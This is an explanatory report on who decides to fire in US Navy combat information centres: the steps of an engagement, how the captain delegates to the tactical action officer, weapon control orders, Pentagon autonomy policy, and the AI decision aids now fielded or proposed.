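# Decision authority and human supervision in naval combat information centres during AI-enabled engagements

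## The combat information centre, its crew and the steps of an engagement

A combat information centre (CIC) is the compartment of a warship in which the crew collects and evaluates sensor data and controls the weapons. The ship's captain, or commanding officer (CO), is responsible for every shot the ship fires. In the US Navy, the tactical action officer (TAO) runs the fight from the CIC hour by hour on the CO's behalf. Both officers depend on a combat system. On nearly all large American surface warships this is Aegis, a set of linked radars, computers, displays and missile launchers that entered service in 1983. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) counts the crew as part of the combat system too. That definition is more useful for studying who decides to fire, because sailors carry out some steps of the decision and software carries out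 others.

American crews have used this arrangement heavily since October 2023, when Houthi forces in Yemen began firing missiles and drones at ships in the Red Sea. On 19 October the destroyer USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles in about ten hours, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025) quotes Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, who judged that crews had fought far more engagements in about a year than the Navy had in the previous fifty years.

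### One contact, from first echo to assessment

Suppose a destroyer's radar picks up an unknown object at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the aircraft carrier that the destroyer escorts. A former destroyer captain gave this example in an interview with Ziezulewicz, and said his first guess would be an American F/A-18 fighter. If the object is 40 nautical miles from the carrier, the crew has about seven minutes to check that guess before it arrives.

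Radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes, which gives an object's direction and distance but not its nationality. Some echoes come from no object at all. Crews in the Red Sea regularly see "leaders", long streaks on the display that look like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then vanish. Aegis filters out part of this clutter, and operators remove more by hand. The former captain worried that a crew used to removing clutter might one day mistake a missile for clutter and remove it too.

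Once the combat system has enough echoes to follow the object, it opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, motion and identity. Tracking operators and their supervisor keep these records accurate. When a drone and a friendly jet appear at the same bearing and range, the radar system or an operator may swap their tracks, giving each object the other's history.

The identification operator, a member of the tracking team, now has to establish what the object is. The operator can use identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because a broken transponder on the aircraft or a fault in the ship's own equipment can also cause it. The operator can also use Link 16, which The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended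 Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes as the data link on which ships and aircraft exchange positions, surveillance tracks and instructions for coordinating weapons and controlling aircraft. The electronic warfare supervisor, an enlisted sailor, manages receivers that pick up other people's radar transmissions, and must tell the TAO at once about any that belong to a known threat.

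The TAO may also do a "hook and look", as crews call it, which means selecting the track on the console, studying it and having the crew query it again. Meanwhile, other ships in the group are looking at the same object, and everyone has to agree on one label for it. The former captain pointed out that a participant can force an identity onto Link 16, which then stands even if another ship disagrees. This means that mistaken labels can also spread over the link.

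Some ships send each other radar measurements, rather than finished tracks, through sensor networks such as the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability. A crew can then follow, and in some cases engage, an object that its own radar has not detected. Rich Calabrese, a director at Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, said in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy’s Ever-Evolving Aegis* that engineers had also fed data from F-35 fighters into Aegis in experiments, though not yet as a funded Navy programme.

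The next step, threat evaluation, is mainly the TAO's job. The air defence coordinator, who manages the air picture and the ship's response to it, makes recommendations to the TAO. Together they compare the object's speed, height and course with what the enemy owns and what friendly aircraft should be doing. A serving officer told Ziezulewicz that a missile coming out of Yemen is easy to recognise from its origin and speed, while drones "just act like airplanes". At 340 knots, the contact could still be a friendly aircraft or a drone.

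If the TAO concludes that the contact is hostile, a person or the software has to choose a weapon. Calabrese described how Aegis software, when pairing weapons with targets, weighs whether to use a long-range missile early, whether the ship can risk waiting, and what it would fire if it waited. Equipment also limits the choice. Some missiles need a separate radar, called an illuminator, to light up the target during their last seconds of flight. Ticonderoga-class cruisers have four illuminators and Arleigh Burke-class destroyers have three, which limits how many of these missiles a ship can guide at once. Missiles with their own radar seekers ease this limit.

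The ship's weapons coordinator, who links the TAO to the weapons, then relays the order to fire by voice or electronically to the missile console operator, who carries it out. The Naval Safety Center's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes an accident in which permission followed this path. A console operator asked the weapons coordinator for permission to "arm and tune" the missiles. The coordinator relayed the request to the TAO, who agreed, and then passed the permission back to the operator. Two other operators, who were tracking the targets for the missile mount, knew only that a lieutenant on the telephone and the first console operator had told them to do it. They did not know which ships they were engaging, so they had little ground on which to object.

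After firing, the crew watches the track to assess the result. It may record a kill, fire again or, if new information arrives, try to call off the engagement. Young groups the sequence into three stages (detect, control and engage), and places identification and most of the judgement under control. Although the steps are listed in order, in practice the watch team has several contacts at different steps at once. The former destroyer captain thought that handling 15 aircraft mixed with missiles and drones was "very, very hard".

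### What the compartment is for

The U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an information sheet for junior officers, lists five information functions of a CIC. Gathering means collecting data from radar, sonar, IFF, lookouts, radio and intelligence reports, among other sources. Processing means sorting and correlating the data and discarding what is not needed. Display means showing the results on consoles, large screens and status boards. The sheet defines evaluation as weighing all available information to arrive at a decision, which the CIC may pass to command as a recommendation. Dissemination means sending the resulting information to the bridge, the weapon stations and other ships.

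The word "recommendation" comes from an older kind of CIC. At the start of the Second World War, according to the Navy's magazine CIC (1945), an officer stood over the radar set and told the bridge when a target appeared. By 1945 the compartment on a model light cruiser held 27 people at plotting tables, radar consoles and telephones. The central figure was the "evaluator", usually the ship's second-in-command. He moved about the room and passed information and suggestions by telephone to the captain, who was elsewhere.

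Young recounts that once radar-directed anti-aircraft weapons arrived, the process from detection to engagement became too fast for people to run by hand, so computers did the calculations that kept radar and missile working together. The TAO took over the evaluator's task and usually gained permission to order fire, which the evaluator had lacked.

A modern CIC is still dim and full of people talking. Ziezulewicz reports that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there. A retired cruiser captain told him that each sailor typically listens to a different voice circuit in each ear, but that the room would look calm to a visitor. The CO now often joins them. For example, a Navy photograph from the Carney's October 2023 battle shows the captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, in the CIC.

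### Who stands the watch

Robertson later told reporters that anti-ship ballistic missiles were so fast that he needed complete confidence in his TAOs, his watch teams and the systems that detect such missiles. Even a captain who is in the room can have to rely on a decision that was prepared or taken by someone else.

The CO designates each TAO in writing and usually grants them weapons release authority, which is permission to order a weapon fired. Navy regulations and orders provide the legal basis for that grant. The training sheet puts the TAO in charge of the CIC in wartime and at general quarters, when the whole crew is at battle stations. In peacetime steaming, a more junior CIC watch officer runs the room and reports to the officer of the deck on the bridge. *This is the TAO* (Okerman, 2019) describes how officers on the carrier USS John C. Stennis qualified first as watch officer,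 then as air defence weapons coordinator and finally as TAO. This typically took six to twelve months and included a six-week course on the ship's self-defence system. One of the carrier's officers said the TAO and the officer of the deck would both have to answer for it if the ship got into trouble.

Further down the chain of command, rank and post do not correspond exactly. A U.S. Navy (2024) photograph from the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea shows an operations specialist, an enlisted sailor, at the console of the anti-air warfare coordinator (the American title for the air defence coordinator).

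On Aegis ships, two further posts deal with the condition of the equipment. The combat systems coordinator monitors how the combat system is set up and how well it is working, and keeps the TAO informed. The combat systems officer of the watch directs the technicians who find and repair faults. Neither role carries authority to approve fire, but what they know matters to every decision to fire, because a TAO who treats the lack of an IFF reply as a warning sign needs to know whether the IFF equipment works. The training sheet, which describes an older generation of ships, includes neither post. In it, the CIC watch officer reports poor radar performance and equipment failures to the officer of the deck, and the crew keeps a status board showing what is out of order and when repairs should finish. The sheet does not list telling the TAO as a separate duty.

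An admiral commands the whole carrier strike group, and a staff officer called the battle watch captain supervises operations on the admiral's behalf. The air and missile defence commander directs air defence for all the ships. That commander is often the captain of a cruiser, who then has to fight one ship and coordinate the defence of several from the same CIC. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had this role in December 2024, when it shot down an F/A-18 from its own carrier. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets it fired at had been tagged "unknown" rather than "friendly".

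Titles vary between ships and navies. On a carrier, the CIC is called the combat direction centre. The weapons coordinator on a large ship was called the "weapons control officer" on the US Navy's older frigates. In the Royal Navy, the compartment is the operations room, and the officer who directs the fight from it is the principal warfare officer, the nearest British counterpart to the TAO. The two officers are trained under different systems, so American evidence about what a TAO may do does not necessarily apply to a British ship.

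### Approval, veto and autonomous engagement

How much of the sequence a person must carry out depends on how the crew has set the combat system beforehand. Under approval, the system prepares an engagement and waits for a human order. Under veto, it goes ahead unless a human stops it. Both arrangements can put the same officer in front of the same display, but the outcomes differ when that officer does nothing. If the TAO is distracted, unsure or talking on another circuit, the ship fires a missile under veto but not under approval. Inaction could therefore let a real attack through under approval or kill friendly forces under veto.

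An engagement is autonomous if the system, once activated, selects and fires at a target without a further human order. This includes engagements that a supervisor could have vetoed but did not, though having a supervisor at the console may well affect how often the system fires at the wrong target.

Calabrese told The War Zone that Aegis "theoretically could operate fully autonomously" and that the limit was how far crews trusted it. He said events now move so fast that there is "really no time for the operator to be in the loop", but that operators who understood what the system was doing could intervene through command by negation. He works for the company that sells the automation, and he was describing where the design is heading rather than what Navy orders permit. Command by negation is an old naval practice between people, in which a subordinate acts on standing guidance unless a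 superior, who is kept informed, forbids it. A human subordinate can notice that something looks odd and ask about it, whereas software does so only where its designers have provided for it.

Even when a person decides to fire, another person with the power to forbid it may not use that power. After the first report that the Gettysburg was firing at friendly jets, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the investigation quoted by Marine Corps Times. The Gettysburg's captain had decided to shoot, so this was not a failure of automation, but it shows that a veto is of little use when the person who holds it learns of the problem after the missile has been launched.

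### Rules and machine learning

Approval and veto describe who makes the final decision, not how the software reaches its recommendation. The phrase "AI-enabled" tends to blur this distinction.

Rule-based automation follows conditions that a person wrote. For example, a rule might alert the TAO if a track is closing faster than a set speed, below a set height, from a set direction and without an IFF reply. Crews enter rules like this into Aegis as doctrine statements. An officer can read such a rule before the watch begins and, after a mistake, find the condition that triggered it. The rule may still be bad or act on bad data.

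In machine learning, developers instead give a program many examples, such as past radar tracks with their correct identities, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and often nobody can state it in a form a watch officer could check. People learn how the model behaves mainly by testing it, and its answers are least reliable in situations unlike those in the examples.

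Published descriptions do not always make clear whether a system uses a trained model or rules written by hand. Calabrese said that newer Aegis algorithms show operators probabilities, or the reasons for the system's selections, but he did not say whether a trained model or an engineer's formula produces the probabilities. The choice of technique also does not determine whether a person or the system decides to fire. A crew can let a simple written rule launch missiles with no further human order, or limit a trained model to suggesting a label for the contact at 10,000 feet.

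## Who may authorise an engagement and how that authority is delegated

Authority to fire a warship's missiles passes down the chain of command. In the United States, the president and the secretary of defense approve the rules of engagement, which set out when and against whom American forces may use force. Fleet and strike group commanders add orders for a particular deployment, which are often narrower. The commanding officer works within both and delegates part of the resulting authority to the tactical action officer, who orders the console operator to fire. The rules for a given deployment and the commanding officer's own battle orders are normally classified, so the public record shows the general framework much better than the terms in force during a particular engagement in the Red Sea.

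### From rules of engagement to the captain

Under the American standing rules of engagement, issued in 2005, a unit commander always has the right and the obligation to defend the unit against a hostile act, such as an incoming missile, or demonstrated hostile intent, meaning signs that an attack is imminent. Other uses of force need further authority. A destroyer captain, for example, needs authorisation from far up the chain of command to protect a foreign merchant ship.

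Under article 0802 of the Navy Regulations, in Chapter 8, *The Commanding Officer*, the commanding officer's (CO's) responsibility for the command is "absolute" unless a competent authority has relieved the CO of it or the regulations provide otherwise. The CO may delegate authority to subordinates "for the execution of details", but remains responsible for the safety and efficiency of the whole command. A CO who authorises the tactical action officer (TAO) to order fire can therefore still order it too, and is still responsible if the TAO shoots at the wrong aircraft under a valid delegation.

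Under the same article, a captain who departs from orders does so on his or her own responsibility and must immediately report the circumstances to whoever gave the orders. The next sentence specifically mentions the captain's duty to take "all necessary and appropriate action in self-defense of the command". Together, these provisions suggest that the drafters foresaw a captain whose orders forbade firing while a missile was approaching.

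Article 0804 also limits delegation, because it requires a commanding officer's orders to conform to law, regulations and the orders of competent authority. A commanding officer whose superiors have reserved a type of engagement for themselves cannot delegate authority for it to the tactical action officer.

Delegated authority also differs from succession to command. If the CO is absent, article 0803 passes the CO's duties to the next officer in rank who is aboard and eligible to command. This officer may well not be the TAO on watch. An officer who takes over temporarily must leave the organisation unchanged, so the TAO would normally keep the same permissions but report to someone else.

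### What the captain hands to the tactical action officer

*Standard Organization and Regulations of the U.S. Navy* (U.S. Navy, 2012) sets out how ships arrange their watches. It lists the tactical action officer (TAO) among the ship control watches, in section 4.15.2, just before the officer of the deck. The combat systems coordinator, the warfare coordinators and the combat systems officer of the watch are covered separately in sections 4.15.10 to 4.15.12. This layout separates the officer who fights the ship from those responsible for the equipment's condition. The admirals who oversee each type of ship can add their own requirements, so a TAO's duties on a carrier may differ from those on a destroyer.

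A written designation gives the TAO's authority to a named, qualified person, so an officer does not acquire it by temporarily taking the TAO's seat. The designation establishes who may stand the watch, while the captain's battle orders typically set out what that officer may shoot at, with which weapons, and when to call the captain first. A TAO can therefore be fully qualified and still have no permission to fire at a particular contact.

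The missile console operator receives the TAO's order through the weapons coordinator and can fire the missile, but has no authority to decide whether to fire. The accident described by the Naval Safety Center shows that permission can be passed down the correct chain while the information that would let the last person notice a mistake is lost along the way.

### Weapons free, weapons tight and weapons hold

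Within the rules of engagement, the commander responsible for air defence also sets how freely ships may fire at aircraft and missiles. American and NATO forces use three weapon control orders for this:

- Under weapons free, a crew may fire at any target that it has not identified as friendly.
- Under weapons tight, it may fire only at targets that it has positively identified as hostile.
- Under weapons hold, it may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order.

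Naval voice procedure often replaces "weapons hold" with "weapons safe". One reason to prefer the naval term is that "weapons hold" could be confused with "hold fire", an emergency order to stop shooting and, if possible, to keep missiles already in flight from reaching their targets.

The contact described earlier is at 10,000 feet, flying at 340 knots towards the carrier and not answering IFF. Under weapons free, the crew could fire if they had not identified it as friendly and the rules of engagement allowed a shot. Under weapons tight, they would need positive evidence that it was hostile, and silence on IFF is poor evidence of that. Under weapons hold, the TAO could fire only if the contact attacked or was clearly about to, or if a superior gave the order.

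The choice of order therefore decides what happens to contacts that nobody can identify. Weapons free suits airspace with no friendly or civilian aircraft, where waiting for proof mostly helps the attacker. Near a carrier launching and recovering jets, it exposes every pilot with a broken transponder to friendly fire. Commanders can reduce this problem by setting different orders for different areas or kinds of target, such as weapons free for ballistic missiles and weapons tight for aircraft. But the crew then has to classify the contact correctly before it knows which order applies, and slow drones and aircraft are hard to tell apart on radar.

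A weapon control order is an instruction to people. If the crew has set Aegis to engage certain tracks by itself and the order then changes from free to tight, someone has to make sure that those settings still fit the new order.

### Command by negation within the group

The admiral commanding a strike group cannot approve every shot by every ship. American naval doctrine therefore divides the group's defence among warfare commanders, including the air and missile defence commander, and lets subordinates act under command by negation. The commander issues guidance in advance, such as which ship defends which sector and what weapon control order applies. When a destroyer's tactical action officer (TAO) decides to engage a track within this guidance, the TAO reports the intention on the group's air defence circuit and proceeds. The air and missile defence commander needs to intervene only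 to forbid the engagement or assign it to another ship.

Under the alternative, positive control, the destroyer would ask permission to fire and wait for an answer. This gives the commander a chance to notice that two ships are about to fire at the same target, or that a friendly jet is returning along that bearing. It also makes every ship's defence depend on one busy person and a working radio circuit. A ship needs no permission to defend itself under either arrangement, so the choice matters most for targets that threaten someone else or are still minutes away.

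Under command by negation, a TAO who hears no objection cannot tell whether the commander agrees, is listening to another circuit, or never received the report. The arrangement is safest when the commander acknowledges each report and has information that the ship lacks. It offers little protection when the commander and the ship are looking at the same wrong label on Link 16.

It also assumes the superior is someone other than the person deciding to fire. In the USS Gettysburg shootdown, the officer who would normally have checked another captain's decision was aboard the ship that was firing, so an outside check had to come from the group's staff on the carrier. A group could reduce this risk by naming in advance an officer on another ship to monitor the cruiser's engagements and veto them if necessary.

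### How much should a captain delegate?

If the captain keeps every decision to fire, the tactical action officer recommends an engagement and the captain approves it. This suits peacetime operations near civilian air routes, where attacks are rare and a mistaken shot would be a disaster. The captain is usually the most experienced tactician aboard and knows most about the political setting. But captains have to sleep, and even when they are awake in the combat information centre, they can study only one contact properly at a time. During a large raid, the other contacts would have to wait.

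A captain can remove the worst delay by delegating authority for self-defence only. The tactical action officer (TAO) may then shoot at a missile heading for the ship but must call the captain about anything else. Such an order is short and fits the Navy Regulations' emphasis on defending the command. It works less well for an escort, whose task is to protect other ships. If a drone passes two miles from the destroyer on its way to a tanker, the TAO has to work out whether shooting it down counts as self-defence before knowing whether to fire or call the captain.

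In sustained combat, there is a stronger case for letting the TAO conduct all air engagements that the rules of engagement and the weapon control order allow. The watch team can then deal with a mixed raid without waiting for approval, and the CO is free to watch for mistakes. Commander Robertson's remark that ballistic missiles required complete confidence in his TAOs and watch teams supports this kind of delegation. The drawback is that the decision to fire may rest with a younger officer six hours into a watch. Delegation this broad makes sense only if the CO has seen each TAO handle difficult cases, including some where the right decision was not to fire.

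A captain can also divide authority by target, for example by letting the tactical action officer (TAO) engage missiles at once but reserving the decision on anything that might have a pilot. Missiles are fast and carry nobody, so the main risk is responding too late. Aircraft usually allow a few more minutes, which the captain can use to avoid shooting down a friendly one. The arrangement fails if the crew mistakes a jet for a missile, because the TAO can then fire without the captain's approval.

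Two American cases show that the decision to engage can go wrong whether the captain keeps it or delegates it. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark, killing 37 sailors, while the captain was out of the CIC and the TAO was running it. The crew fired nothing in defence. In July 1988 the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes, who was in his CIC, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and ordered it shot down, killing 290 people. In both cases, the watch team's understanding of the contact mattered at least as much as who held the authority.

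### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

A separate US Department of Defense policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), covers weapons that can choose and fire at a target by themselves. The current public version of Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced one from 2012. Its central rule is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

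The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the secretary of war, as the administration now calls the secretary of defense, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September. The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early October 2026, though it may have finished one without releasing it.

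The 2023 directive does not quantify "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, notes that the phrase has no formal or agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations defended this vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right amount of judgement varies with a weapon's operating environment. It also depends on the time available, the weapon's function and the ways in which it might fail.

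In a CIC, this judgement can therefore be made before a target appears. If a sea-skimming missile is detected less than a minute from impact, the relevant human decision may be the captain's choice that morning of which tracks the combat system could engage by itself. If a contact is seven minutes away, a person has time to examine it. The directive's wording can cover both cases, but it does not define the boundary between them.

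Several nearby provisions of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time, an area and other limits that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must make clear to trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have the training to use judgement in this sense, and the directive also sets testing requirements. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

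### The directive's categories of weapon

The directive, as quoted by Just Security, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can engage targets without further human orders once activated. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one monitored by a person who can end an engagement. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

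These categories correspond fairly closely to approval and veto. The same Aegis system is a semi-autonomous weapon when its crew sets it to approval and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon when they set it to veto. Just Security makes a similar point about Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack by itself, although operators have used it with a person making the final decision on each target. For review, the directive classes a weapon with both modes as autonomous.

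The boundary is least clear where an operator selects a group. The directive's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft or flotilla of enemy vessels. A TAO who designates a flight of eight drones and lets the software decide which missile goes to which drone is still selecting the targets. But if the drones scatter, three more appear on the same bearing, and the software treats all eleven as the group the TAO approved, the software has selected three targets itself. Just Security raises the same difficulty with a tank formation that disperses before a drone swarm arrives, and recommends that the department specify how tightly an operator must define a group.

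### The exemption for defending crewed ships

New autonomous weapons normally need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. If developers change an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or operating environment so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it, the process starts over.

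Most automated air defence on a crewed warship can avoid this review. The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" in local defence of a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack uses enough missiles or drones to overwhelm the defenders. The defence may be networked, so the sensor and the launcher need not be on the same ship. A similar exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vessels.

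The exemption probably exists because sailors may die if their ship waits too long, and because there is little doubt about what a missile diving at a destroyer is. Its conditions still limit it. Somebody has to be supervising. The attack has to be fast or large, and a lone aircraft seven minutes away may be neither. The target has to be materiel, which plainly includes a drone. It presumably includes a fighter too, although the paragraph that grants the exemption does not address the person inside.

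The exemption removes only the senior review. The rule on human judgement and the requirements for legal review, training and testing still apply. Officials must also document why a weapon qualifies, before development and again before fielding. Regional commanders must ensure that their forces do not use an exempt weapon for other purposes without specific approval. For example, a strike group could not use automatic settings meant for close defence to hunt aircraft at long range without that approval.

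The conditions concern how crews will use the weapon and who supervises it, not the technique inside it. A developer could replace a written rule for judging threats with a trained model, and the system would still qualify if its intended use stayed the same. The directive's general requirements for AI would apply, including that relevant staff understand the technology and can switch off a system that misbehaves. But the three senior officials might not have to review the change, even though a trained model can fail in ways that a watch officer could not find by reading a set of rules.

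### Does the phrase constrain anything?

Critics of the directive think it allows almost anything. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that it showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for such weapons, but called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability concerns they raise. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) reported experts' view that the revision added ethical principles and a flowchart of go/no-go decisions but did not forbid anyone to develop or deploy autonomous weapons. The directive's standard of appropriate judgement also depends on the circumstances, so it rules out few engagements if an officer can always argue that very little judgement was appropriate because very little time was available.

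Defenders of the directive reply that it works through procedure. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, agrees that the policy bans nothing and never uses the phrase "human in the loop", but points out that anyone proposing an autonomous weapon must pass a very rigorous senior review or qualify for an exemption. Defenders can add that a fixed rule would suit naval combat badly. Requiring human approval for every shot could lose a ship to a missile raid, but a rule loose enough for that raid would allow too little human control over firing at a single unidentified aircraft.

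This reply is weaker for a ship's CIC than for most other places, because supervised defence of crewed ships is exempt from the review it relies on. Outsiders also have difficulty checking how the review works. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. In practice, the more definite requirements around the phrase are the main constraint on a warship. The directive would clearly prohibit a combat system that gave no sign of what it was about to do or that its crew could not switch off, but it might allow one that gave the TAO four seconds to object.

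U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, which is already law, covers notification when the department waives the directive's requirements. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate's draft defence bill for the following year would go much further, writing the human judgement standard and the review process into statute. The bill would also require that operators can supervise a system and intervene or end its action, that fail-safes allow manual control, and that the system records how it selected targets.

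These provisions would give a TAO a more definite standard to cite than "appropriate". But they would not set a minimum time for a veto, and the same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Members of Congress were still negotiating the final version when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported on the bill.

Military doctrine seems to be moving towards having humans initiate fewer actions. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, covers a revision of joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, in contrast to current practice, in which a human starts it. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions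 and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

If "AI" includes rule-based automation, that assurance is hard to reconcile with a ship whose Aegis system fires unless an operator vetoes it. If "AI" excludes such automation, the assurance does not cover the automatic settings that the ship already has. The doctrine is mainly about choosing targets for attack, so how it applies to a ship defending itself is also uncertain.

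In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS instead argues for treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems, so a decision aid that only ranks threats could arguably fall outside it, even if tired officers accept nearly all its recommendations. CSIS's proposal would bring more of the CIC's software under review, but it would also mean more reviews and a long argument about which display or filter counts as part of the weapon.

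### British and Australian policy

British policy uses similar language but puts more weight on who in the defence organisation is responsible for AI. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence committed to "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. JSP 936, a ministry-wide directive on dependable AI published in November 2024, turns the ministry's ethical principles into duties for the organisations that develop, buy and use AI. Each must have a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. A machine-learning threat evaluator in a Royal Navy operations room would come under JSP 936 even if it only made recommendations, whereas the American directive focuses on weapons.

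"Context-appropriate" is as open to interpretation as "appropriate levels". JSP 936 is also a policy for managing AI across the armed forces and does not specify when a principal warfare officer may open fire. That depends on rules of engagement and the captain's orders, which are classified in Britain too.

Australia is a useful comparison because its Hobart-class destroyers carry Aegis. In a 2019 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the Australian government described human control as a series of stages, from legal review and design, through testing and training, to mission orders and a review afterwards. On this view, the officer at the console is one of many people exercising control. This is a realistic description of naval air defence, because so much is decided before the missile appears. But the approach also makes it easier for each person to assume that someone at another stage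 has done the checking.

### Who may recommend, approve, veto and stop

The table below shows how authority might be divided in a strike group on an American destroyer whose CO has delegated authority over all permitted air engagements to the TAO. "Approve" means giving permission to fire, "veto" means forbidding an engagement before launch, and "stop" means calling it off after the order to fire. Many entries could differ under another captain's or navy's orders.

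| Person or system | Recommend | Approve | Veto | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike group commander, or the battle watch captain with delegated authority | Seldom needs to | Yes, for engagements reserved to the group | Yes | Yes, by ordering the ship to cease or hold fire |
| Air and missile defence commander | Yes, to the group commander | Yes, and can assign a target to a ship | Yes, by negation | Yes, by order to the ship |
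| CO | Yes, to superiors | Yes, within the rules of engagement | Yes, over the TAO and the combat system | Yes |
| TAO | Yes, to the CO on reserved matters | Yes, within the CO's delegation | Yes, over the watch team and the combat system | Yes |
| Air defence coordinator | Yes, to the TAO | Only if the CO has delegated it | No, but should object to a suspected mistake | Passes on the order and can urge the TAO to give it |
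| Missile console operator | Reports what the console shows | No | No, but should question an unclear order | Carries out the order |
| Technical experts | Yes, on the condition of the equipment | No | No, but can warn that data or weapons are unreliable | Can urge the TAO to stop |
| Combat system under approval | Yes | No | No | Carries out the command, where the weapon allows it |
| Combat system under veto | Displays the engagement it is about to carry out | Needs no further approval once the crew has activated it | No | Carries out the command, where the weapon allows it |

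## What AI systems do in naval air defence: fielded, on trial and proposed

As of late October 2026, there appears to be no public evidence that machine learning has authorised a missile launch from a warship. The trained models that navies and companies describe in public detect objects, raise alerts or recommend actions, and most are still on trial, on order or only proposed. Classified systems may do more. Even without machine learning, a person may not have approved every launch, because Aegis can already fire automatically under written rules.

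Public statements often make it hard to tell which systems are in service. In a headline, "fields" may mean only that a navy has signed a contract for a system. The table lists the main systems, starting with those closest to regular use.

| System | Status | What goes in and what comes out | Does it learn from data? | Human decision it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin's radar pattern recognition | In service, according to its maker | Radar data in; help with detecting, tracking and identifying threats out | Probably | What a contact is |
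| AI in shore-based maritime operations centres | Partly in use | Large data sets in; summaries and possible courses of action out | Not stated | How a fleet commander uses ships |
| Intelligent Perception System | On order for five destroyers | Camera and infrared images in; labelled vessels and alerts out | Yes | How the bridge crew responds to nearby vessels |
| Startle | Tried at sea in 2021 | Sensor feeds in; alerts and recommendations out | Reportedly, without details | Which contact to examine first |
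| Sycoiea | Tried at sea in 2021 | Air picture in; most pressing threat and suggested weapon out | Reportedly, without details | What to engage, and with what |
| Battlespace-monitoring agent for Aegis | Development contract due to end in 2023; no known outcome | Shared tactical picture in; alerts out | Yes | What the watch team attends to |
| Decision aids for the Integrated Combat System | Planned | Ship positions and missile stocks in; engagement options out | Perhaps a little | Which ship fires which weapon |
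| Air and missile defence decision aid | Design study from 2020 | Threat data in; decision options out | Proposed | Most steps of an engagement |

### In service or on order

Lockheed Martin, which sells trained models for naval air defence, makes the most direct claim that they are already in use. *How Faster Delivery, Higher Quality and Teamwork are Helping the U.S. Navy* (2024) describes one of the company's "fielded" AI technologies as recognising patterns that a person with conventional software would miss. The company says this helps naval radars detect, track and identify new threats. If so, a trained model may already influence the label on a contact before the tactical action officer (TAO) sees it, and the TAO may not know that it did. But Lockheed Martin named neither the product nor any ship that carries it, and gave no test results. There seems to be no independent confirmation.

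AI has also reached the maritime operations centres, the headquarters from which fleet commanders direct their ships, but officers describe its progress differently. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) reported remarks made in April by Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, the head of Naval Information Forces. He spoke mostly in the future tense about a "human-machine team" that would anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend responses. Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner said the same month that AI products were already active in the centres, according to ExecutiveBiz's *The Navy's AI Playbook*. She listed three uses: modelling possible responses to an enemy, making sense of large amounts of data, and automating exchanges between machines. Both officers could be right if some tools are running but most of the integration is still to come.

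Neither of them described software that approves firing. An operations centre decides matters such as where a destroyer patrols, usually long before its crew has a contact to assess. A bad forecast at that centre could still affect an engagement, for example by leading a crew to expect an attack from the wrong direction.

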